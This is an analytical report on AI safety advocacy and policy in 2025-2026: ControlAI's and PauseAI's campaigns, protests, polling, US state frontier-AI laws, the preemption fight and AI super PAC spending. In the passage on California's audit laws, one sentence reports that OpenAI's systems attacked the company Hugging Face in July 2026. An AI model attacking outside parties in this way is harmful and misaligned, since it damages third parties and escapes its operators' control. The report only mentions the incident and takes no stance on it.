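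Counted this way, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. But ControlAI had a harder job. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's pace is still impressive for three people working on an unfamiliar and alarming subject.

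The Big Ask, run by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. It demanded a binding national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, which no country had yet adopted. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than a hundred organisations joined the coalition, and 64 per cent of MPs signed the motion. Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, since Parliament hardly ever debates them. But eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a Climate Change Bill, which became law in November 2008.

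At a similar age, ControlAI had two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, had proposed the amendment in March 2026 with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and would require an official report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared.

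Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff, and in 2005 most people already accepted that the climate was changing, so ControlAI could hardly have matched its results. Friends of the Earth won by putting pressure on MPs through their own constituents, which is what PauseAI recommends. In ControlAI's one attempt at something similar, British subscribers to its mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluators estimate produced five to ten signatures. A meeting with a trained adviser is a far better way to collect signatures. Emails might matter more when an MP has to decide whether to defy a party leader over a vote, but nobody has tested that.

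ControlAI has had much less access to ministers. British governments control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a bill without ministers' support rarely becomes law. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. These figures don't prove that the companies got their way, since ministers are supposed to meet the businesses they may regulate. ControlAI also chose to concentrate on ordinary MPs and peers, although it did brief the Prime Minister's office. But its supporters in Parliament now have to persuade ministers who hear from the industry or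 its allies nearly every day.

A campaign can also lose this kind of support in an election. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, took years to build a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs, but had 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. ControlAI has recruited from several parties, which protects it against one party's collapse, but it must still brief many new members after each election.

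Results in other countries are harder to judge. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, whose laws matter far more to the leading companies, the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress in person over a similar period, and the staff of many more. The United States does not yet have an equivalent of the British signature count.

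### Giving politicians a reason to act

Da Rui and Fournes describe a politician who hears an excellent briefing and believes it, but does nothing because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the subject. They say they met such a politician at a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, told them she agreed with them but needed more public support.

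Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares a politician's position to a fund manager's. A manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market, but one who loses money alone loses clients. A politician who takes up an unusual cause runs the same lopsided risk. If many respectable people are visibly worried about AI, taking their side becomes much safer.

PauseAI wants to build a constituency, and it borrows a test of success from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians take notice of a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means that its members seem serious and respectable, unity means that they want the same thing, and commitment means that they will give up time or comfort for the cause. PauseAI expects to influence politicians mainly through numbers, unity and commitment, and leaves arguing in person to a few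 experienced volunteers. Clumsy letters are therefore no great problem, because a politician's office mostly notices how many people wrote and how much trouble they took. The organisation has built a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute, which makes it easy to increase the number of emails but means that each one shows little commitment.

Da Rui and Fournes, who cast PauseAI as the change agent in Bill Moyer's scheme, set out five conditions that they think an international pause requires:

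1. Public support is visible enough that leaders gain by signing a treaty.
2. Enough experts and other influential people agree that pausing is the responsible course.
3. Several major powers want a treaty strongly enough that staying out looks unattractive.
4. The technical and legal framework is ready.
5. Somebody can turn a sudden event into political action.

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI can help supply the first, third and fifth, and they leave expert opinion and treaty design mostly to others. The third looks the hardest to achieve. A treaty depends above all on the United States and China, but PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia and no longer endorses the leaders of the American group that shares its name. Da Rui and Fournes hope that public pressure elsewhere would give another government a reason to convene talks, as Britain did at Bletchley Park.

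Much of the theory concerns how to grow without collapsing. PauseAI trains organisers who train others, and tries to recruit through friendship more than advertising. It draws partly on sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. McAdam compared applicants who went with those who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before.

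PauseAI's volunteers have provided some of the better evidence on whether politicians lack information or incentives. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's article, a founder of its Australian group recalled an MP's assistant telling him that no constituent had ever raised AI. He found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that about four in five Australians worried about AI's harms, but he later decided that worried people just don't write to their MPs. That fits PauseAI's view that politicians lack incentives. But a fellow founder, a maths teacher with no political connections, reported that emailing and meeting politicians gradually changed what some of them thought, and that one MP offered a meeting after a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania. ControlAI's view that politicians lack information therefore seems right too, in a country where hardly anyone is briefing them.

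Bricmont's remark is weaker evidence than PauseAI suggests, because asking campaigners for more public support is also a polite way to turn them down. Da Rui and Fournes concede that earlier international restrictions, such as those on human cloning, did not need a strong constituency. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have so much to gain from continuing. This is reasonable, though it also means that the constituency would have to be much larger than any AI safety advocates have organised so far.

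#### Who might take the movement over

A commenter on the article passed on a worry from a private discussion, that cleverer people could redirect the political energy of a popular movement to other ends. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to control the railways and which, in the critics' view, ended up serving them. AI companies might likewise turn public alarm into rules that protect their own position. Another commenter replied that this could happen to any attempt at regulation, whether a popular movement or a few experts had asked for it. The first agreed in part but thought private negotiation was less vulnerable to it.

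Da Rui replied that a movement with a precise demand, trained members and a clear structure is harder to capture than a crowd. Each national chapter of PauseAI must accept the same core positions, and the international organisation can withdraw its right to use the name. The movement still faces pressure to drift. The maths teacher in Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Leaders can keep returning to extinction when they meet politicians, but many of the supporters a politician counts would have joined for other reasons.

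### How many people turn out

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. Its largest as of mid-2026 took place in London in February 2026, when about 300 people marched from OpenAI's office to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI organised the march with groups concerned about AI's present harms. Da Rui and Fournes claimed it was the largest AI safety protest anywhere up to then.

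PauseAI's money was due to run out in October 2026, and they estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team going. A budget of about $1 million would pay for more organisers and expansion in Asia, and $3.5 million for a much larger staff and the first paid campaigns. Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would create a large and effective movement within two years.

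The movement continued after October, and PauseAI's British group led a march to Downing Street on 21 November. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the attendance at "hundreds". According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, one marcher wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems, and another called for international regulation. Some supporters had hoped that protests would double in size every seven months, which would have meant a turnout of about 700. The reports are too vague to show whether that many came. The march is also weak evidence about the international organisation's finances, because national groups are expected to raise their own money. PauseAI does not appear to have announced whether it found new funding.

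At the same time, a new campaign called Irreplaceable planned a national walkout for 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters demanded a freeze on rapid development and more careful regulation by Congress. This coalition can reach far more people than PauseAI, but most of its members have other main causes. Nearly all of them are also on the left of American politics, whereas PauseAI tries to stay out of party politics.

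On 14 November another group, Stop the AI Race, asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen the following week. It had announced rallies in about 20 cities. Around 150 people came to the one outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). A student there compared the movement to a whisper that could become loud if enough people kept whispering together.

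Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI have a more ambitious plan, a march on Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. On the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask people to pledge to attend and promise to set a date only if 100,000 do so. By the end of May 2026, they had 1,056 pledges. MIRI was still asking for pledges in August, and the march does not seem to have taken place.

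The designer of the pledge page justified the threshold in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* by saying that it is not obvious that small protests achieve anything. According to the book's website, a small march can also send the wrong message. PauseAI disagrees and uses small protests to train organisers and attract the next few hundred people. A conditional pledge saves supporters from a wasted journey, but it gives them nothing to do together while they wait. Da Rui and Fournes's theory is that people commit to difficult things through others they know. If they are right, a form on a website would draw a slow response.

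### What voters put first

Survey results on AI depend heavily on the question. When pollsters ask whether people favour regulation, most say yes. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Respondents lose nothing by agreeing, and the question does not cover what they would give up to get such rules.

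An AP-NORC poll before the November 2026 midterm elections asked voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reported that about four in ten chose new laws on AI, compared with about eight in ten for the cost of living and seven in ten for an end to the war with Iran. AI regulation did about as well as investigating the Trump administration, and better than ending military aid to Israel. That is a strong showing for a subject that few politicians discussed five years earlier, although people could name as many priorities as they liked.

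The hardest test of AI's importance to voters is a question that lets them choose only one issue. In the election-day survey reported in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy. The rest were split among all other issues, including AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in a Gallup poll shortly before the election.

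People feel much more strongly about AI when it affects the place where they live. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. A politician who reads these surveys together might reasonably block a data centre and promise some regulation, but leave the work on a global treaty to others.

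PauseAI's strategy does not require most voters to put AI first, because a small group of single-issue voters can decide a close election. National averages would hardly show such a group, but the polls do show that it does not yet exist on a large scale. Widespread agreement gives organisers many people to approach, but the 2026 turnouts suggest they have reached few of them.

### Leverage and a party home

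Leicht agrees that advocates lack organised public support, but he does not think better organising alone would solve the problem. He argues that they succeeded in 2023 because politicians who knew nothing about AI wanted experts to explain it, and the experts who came were often worried about safety. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Prime Minister, met several of them, and afterwards set up a national AI safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit. Two years later, politicians believed they had formed their own opinions. The experts had also taken sides in public, for instance over SB 1047, a disputed Californian safety bill, and a politician's assistant could find out which side in a few minutes.

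ControlAI repeatedly met British politicians who had apparently never heard its argument, and it won many of them over without softening it. This seems to contradict Leicht, but he was writing about the countries that lead in AI, above all the United States. Britain has less to lose by regulating American companies and less power over them. Leicht doubted that even thorough laws in less important jurisdictions could change what the leading developers do.

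He looked for three kinds of leverage and found none. Voters said they liked safety rules but did not choose candidates because of them. Neither party had adopted the cause. American conservatives associated it with Joe Biden's administration, so it suffered when Republicans won, yet Democrats had done little to defend it. The third possibility was what people in Washington call Secret Congress, the large amount of legislation that passes quietly with votes from both parties because it costs little and nobody is watching. Slowing down AI does not fit that description because it is expensive and attracts attention.

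Leicht warned against two tempting responses. One was to replace the term "AI safety" with "AI security" while asking for the same laws, which he thought politicians would see through at once. The other was to accept small victories, such as state laws and alliances with workers afraid for their jobs or environmentalists opposed to data centres. He thought these would do little about superintelligence and would make enemies. He expected opponents to blame the safety movement the next time a clumsy law closed a few young companies.

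By late 2026, some of Leicht's argument was out of date. Four in ten voters wanted AI laws to be a high priority, although he had written that safety was nowhere on the public's list of priorities. Political committees were spending heavily on candidates who favoured AI safety. Leicht had accepted that accidents might change the politics but thought it unwise to count on them. The AI incidents of 2026 were serious enough to alarm people but did not cause large-scale destruction.

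His warning about alliances has become more relevant. PauseAI's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses worry about employment to start a conversation about extinction. In France this led to demonstrations in three cities, an estimated thousand or more emails to decision-makers and six partner organisations. PauseAI also says that people who came to the London march in February because of present harms ended up supporting a pause. In Tilly's terms, such a campaign gains numbers but risks unity. A government could satisfy people worried about their jobs with retraining or compensation, and the neighbours of a data centre by having it built elsewhere, without slowing the development of superintelligence.

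Leicht's advice that advocates save their political capital for the fights most worth winning assumes that those fights will come while there is still time. A campaigner who expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to save any. Leicht saw that the timing was bad, but he thought that repeating a failed approach faster would only use up the time left.

### Research or advocacy

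Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for safety laws. In a series of LessWrong articles in May 2025, he argued that funders should move money from research to advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, the main problem was that AI companies profit from taking risks with other people's lives. He argued that only people with power over the companies could change that, and that research would not persuade them unless somebody presented it to them. Green-Lowe had a financial interest in the argument, since his organisation was running out of money and was asking the same funders for support.

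The ratio alone does not settle the matter. A team of specialists may take a year to write a good proposal that one lobbyist can then present to a hundred offices. One of PauseAI's Australian directors told a technical researcher that their meetings with politicians "could not work if we couldn't point to technical research". The MIRI researcher who dissented from the turn to politics similarly argued that regulators cannot write safety standards until somebody knows what to measure. The best use of the next donation depends on whether politicians are already ignoring usable proposals. MIRI's draft treaty and ControlAI's bills suggest that politicians were often doing so by 2026.

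Leicht also cautions that if politicians distrust the movement's agenda, sending more people to present it could harden their resistance, and a donor might do better to fund work on what the agenda should be. Some people think private diplomacy would achieve more than a public campaign, with less risk of capture. Campaigns may also divert money from more useful work. Da Rui and Fournes list this among the ways PauseAI could fail, and admit that it is hard to detect, because nobody can see what a donor would otherwise have funded. They try to bring in donors who would not otherwise have given to AI safety.

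Donors who favour advocacy still have to choose between organisations, and the name that PauseAI and PauseAI US share complicates the choice. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, one person argued that whatever either group did would affect the other's reputation. A critic of PauseAI US said he would give it nothing while Holly Elmore was associated with it. He also would not give to PauseAI while it kept the same name and failed to describe accurately how closely the two groups had been linked at the start. Another reader was drawn to PauseAI US because he wanted to support causes that would not soon receive a lot of money from Anthropic, and he thought Elmore's hostility to Anthropic's employees made her group unlikely to receive it.

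Lgonza and a co-author made the strongest claim, calling ControlAI's work among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI. Their figures support only the smaller claim that a few people can obtain a politician's signature cheaply. To compare that with research or organising voters, a donor would need to know how much each signature raises the chance of a binding law, and no signature is yet known to have led to one.

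## When policy counts as having failed, and where advocates turn next

By the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had binding safety laws for frontier AI, but none limited how powerful a system a company may build. Whether that record is a failure depends on what an advocate wanted. Advocates who wanted companies to publish their safety plans have succeeded in three states, but no state has imposed the pause that others wanted. For someone deciding when to use a fallback plan, a policy has failed if the binding rule its supporters think necessary is not in force by the time dangerous systems exist.

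Policies can fail in five ways. One is defeat, when someone with the power to block a policy does so, as when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024. Another is delay, when nobody rejects the policy but the decision keeps slipping. When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell in June 2026 whether Congress could pass an AI law that year, she answered, "It's June," and by December there was still no comprehensive federal law.

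In dilution, lawmakers pass a bill after removing the parts that would have constrained companies most, as with California's SB 53, which replaced SB 1047. In a reversal, they pass a rule and later weaken or repeal it, as Colorado did with its 2024 law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and health care. In May 2026 the state's governor signed a replacement that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

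The last kind of failure is a policy that takes effect too late. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers, but only from January 2028. Nobody can say yet whether that is too late, because it depends on how fast AI advances. Advocates recognise a defeat immediately, but the other kinds of failure can look like progress for months or years.

### California's two attempts

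State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch such a model off, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and would have had to submit to outside audits. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi thought most of this amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

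OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against the bill. According to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, complaining that it focused on hypothetical extinction risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. Newsom argued in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

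Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, so his objection to size thresholds cannot have been decisive. The bill's demands had changed much more than its scope. SB 53 drops the compulsory audits and the off switch. It requires developers to publish their safety protocols, protects employees who report dangers, and requires more disclosure from companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Wiener had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025), and drew on a report by a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto.

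Even SB 1047 fell far short of a pause. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. California's rules begin at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher, and allow companies to train above that level, so every model that California regulates as a frontier model would be illegal under the treaty. The off switch was the only part of either bill that resembled a halt, and the company would have controlled it.

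### What New York and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act follows the model of California's SB 53. Legislators overhauled it in 2026, and it now covers developers above the same computing threshold and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Like SB 53, it mainly requires disclosure and does not require independent audits.

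Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for developers by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law's requirements. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Every three months, they must also send it a confidential summary of any risks they have assessed from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a dangerous system could exist inside a company long before the public sees it.

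From 2028, SB 315 requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer is following its framework. The company writes the framework itself, so it could pass the audit with a lax one. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The bill also forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This looks a little like the licensing that ControlAI wants, but the statement covers names, addresses and owners, and does not require evidence that the model is safe.

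California returned to audits in the same year with two companion laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent organisations that can assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. Neither law forces developers to submit their models for assessment. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

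California's voluntary scheme could still make Illinois's compulsory audits more useful, because Illinois will need competent auditors who do not depend on the companies, and few exist. The nonprofit METR used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's systems on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the site of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. California has until January 2028 to certify its first assessors.

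### The fight over preemption

Congress could undo much of this through preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans first added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This was a large but purely defensive victory for advocates of regulation, since it placed no duty on any AI company. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed later that year. Wiener said of the idea that "it keeps coming back".

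President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

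Political pressure had effects before any court could settle the question. Colorado rewrote its law while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the state senate after the White House told the senate's leader that it was "an unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back, so its defeat may be temporary.

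The most serious federal bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it to challenge state laws in court.

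The two introduced a formal version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those three areas make up most of the state laws. In November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would instead use "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. For example, the July text would stop another state from copying Illinois's audits, while the outline would allow it if that state's audits were stricter than those in the federal law.

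*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit AI that automates AI research, whereas Trahan's bill would let companies continue if they disclosed the work and had it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

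A pause treaty would have to go through the federal government, so its supporters have no lasting reason to keep AI policy with the states. They oppose federal preemption because the bills so far would give them little in exchange for the powers states would lose.

### Taking the demand elsewhere

Political scientists would call the move from Congress to the state legislatures venue shifting, which means taking a demand to another legislature, country or authority after the first has refused it. It was the first fallback AI safety advocates used on a large scale, though few of them planned it as one. Ted Lieu, the congressman who had signed an early statement on extinction risk, explained the reasoning to reporters in June 2026, saying that until Congress could act, "you're going to have to have states do this in the meantime".

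States have more power over AI companies than their size suggests. Supporters of the Illinois law estimated that the three states with frontier laws account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A company is unlikely to give up so many customers to avoid publishing a safety plan, and once it has written one for California it can reuse most of it in Illinois. The law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" without federal action. (Law firms sell advice on compliance, so they have some reason to make new laws sound important.)

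The same reasoning does not apply to a pause. A company will accept some paperwork to stay in a large market, but a ban on training its next model would threaten its whole business, so it would fight much harder or leave. American states also cannot sign treaties, and they have no way to slow a Chinese developer.

Other countries can sign treaties, which is one reason ControlAI works in Britain and Canada. By spring 2026, its campaigns there had won signatures, parliamentary hearings and a proposed amendment, but no law. Even a British law that allowed ministers to shut down data centres would apply only to those in Britain. Britain's better hope is to influence other governments, as it did by inviting them to Bletchley Park in 2023.

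The European Union has a much larger market, so companies are more likely to adapt to its rules. But a company can also use one authority's rules to resist another's. After SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as complying with California's requirements because it had signed the EU's voluntary code for AI developers. So when advocates turn to a second venue, companies may use a weak standard there to argue against a stronger one at home.

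A group of middle-sized countries would have leverage that no American state has. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, so together they could slow every frontier developer by refusing to sell. But each would give up one of its most valuable industries, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Such a coalition would probably need American consent, so advocates would still have to persuade the government they were trying to bypass.

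### Whether small wins are poisoned

Leicht warned against small victories in early 2025, before California, New York and Illinois had passed their frontier AI laws. He called such victories politically poisoned wins, and counted strict enforcement of existing European rules among them. He expected opponents to collect embarrassing headlines about each law and use them when a more important bill came up for a vote. He also thought the wins would change little, so he saw no good reason to take that risk. He suggested that advocates might gain credibility by publicly distancing themselves from this kind of legislation.

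His prediction about the political cost has not held up well. He worried about stories of young companies closing because of a clumsy law, but the state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, far more compute than nearly any start-up can afford. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, but by June 2026, according to Semafor, it was urging Congress to build on the state laws, including the one in Illinois. Illinois also passed a stricter law after California's, whereas one would expect later laws to be weaker if each win used up goodwill.

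The laws provoked opposition, as Leicht expected. A draft of Trump's order on state AI laws described SB 53 as burdensome, according to The New Republic, and the industry's donors spent $8 million to keep the author of New York's law out of Congress. But this opposition has not yet stopped further state laws from passing, except perhaps in Utah.

Leicht's other claim, that such wins change little, is harder to refute. The state laws don't make any developer train a smaller model or wait longer. They do provide information, since Illinois will learn about serious incidents and risks from unreleased models. A government would need much the same information to enforce a stricter rule.

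The state laws have also given supporters of regulation something to bargain with. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that the industry's real aim was "a harmonized national approach", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Companies had much less reason to want a federal law when there were no state laws to harmonise. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states' laws differ, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Leicht could answer that exchanging state disclosure laws for a federal one would not affect the development of superintelligence, and he would be right about the bills introduced so far.

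### Changing who legislates

If legislators refuse, advocates can also try to replace them. In 2026 both sides did this through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The committee against strict regulation, Leading the Future, got its money mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its main rival, Public First, received money from Anthropic and people worried about AI safety.

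Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Those success rates, 59 and 85 per cent, are weak evidence of which committee was more effective, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. The individual races are better evidence. The amounts in the table come from NDTV Profit, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Guardrails Alliance is a smaller committee that favours regulation.

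| Candidate and race | Money from AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | $15 million for him from Public First, $8 million against him from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for her from Leading the Future and a linked committee | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, California House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
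| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6 million for her from Public First | Won |
| Aaron Flint, Montana House | More than $500,000 for him from Leading the Future, more than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, California House | More than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |

The industry's best-known success was the defeat in June of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so money alone does not explain the result. Many OpenAI employees were angry about the industry's victory, and Brockman then withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give. Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

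Both networks pulled back before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that they put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winner of the Florida governor's race, but he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

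Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won nearly everywhere, including in places where AI was a minor issue, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Voters could name any number of other concerns alongside AI in that poll, and when they had to pick one issue in the AP survey, most chose an issue other than AI.

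Much of the anger was about local building projects. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, named opposition to them as an influence on key races. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned extinction in his victory speech, accusing technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning of it. But neither of the two large committees campaigned for a pause. Both promote AI but disagree about how closely the government should supervise it.

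#### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so an AI law would need at least four Republican votes there. It would also have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every member voted and all the Democrats stayed together, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

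Investigations are easier because committee chairs can order them without the president's agreement. Lau and colleagues expect the Democrats to investigate how AI companies report safety incidents, among many other things. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to help write bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

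The Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. This is the closest any proposal before the new Congress has come to a pause. It would apply only after a company had built the model, whereas MIRI and PauseAI want to stop the training.

The states will probably remain the easier venue. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 of the 50 governorships. Any of those states could copy Illinois's law in 2027, unless Congress prevents it.

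### Two readings of the same record

Some campaigners for a pause take SB 1047 as proof that moderation fails. The bill would have covered only a handful of companies and mainly required them to write down their safety plans and follow them. The industry fought it anyway, and the governor vetoed it. These campaigners argue that if a modest bill provokes as much opposition as a radical one, advocates gain nothing by being modest and should ask openly for what they think is necessary.

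People who worked on the California bills drew the opposite lesson. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of its sponsors, said in a California State Senate press release that "we're just getting started". He then worked on SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed his documents about it. After the bill became law, he told The New Republic that no American jurisdiction had ever said so clearly that catastrophic risk from AI was worth taking seriously.

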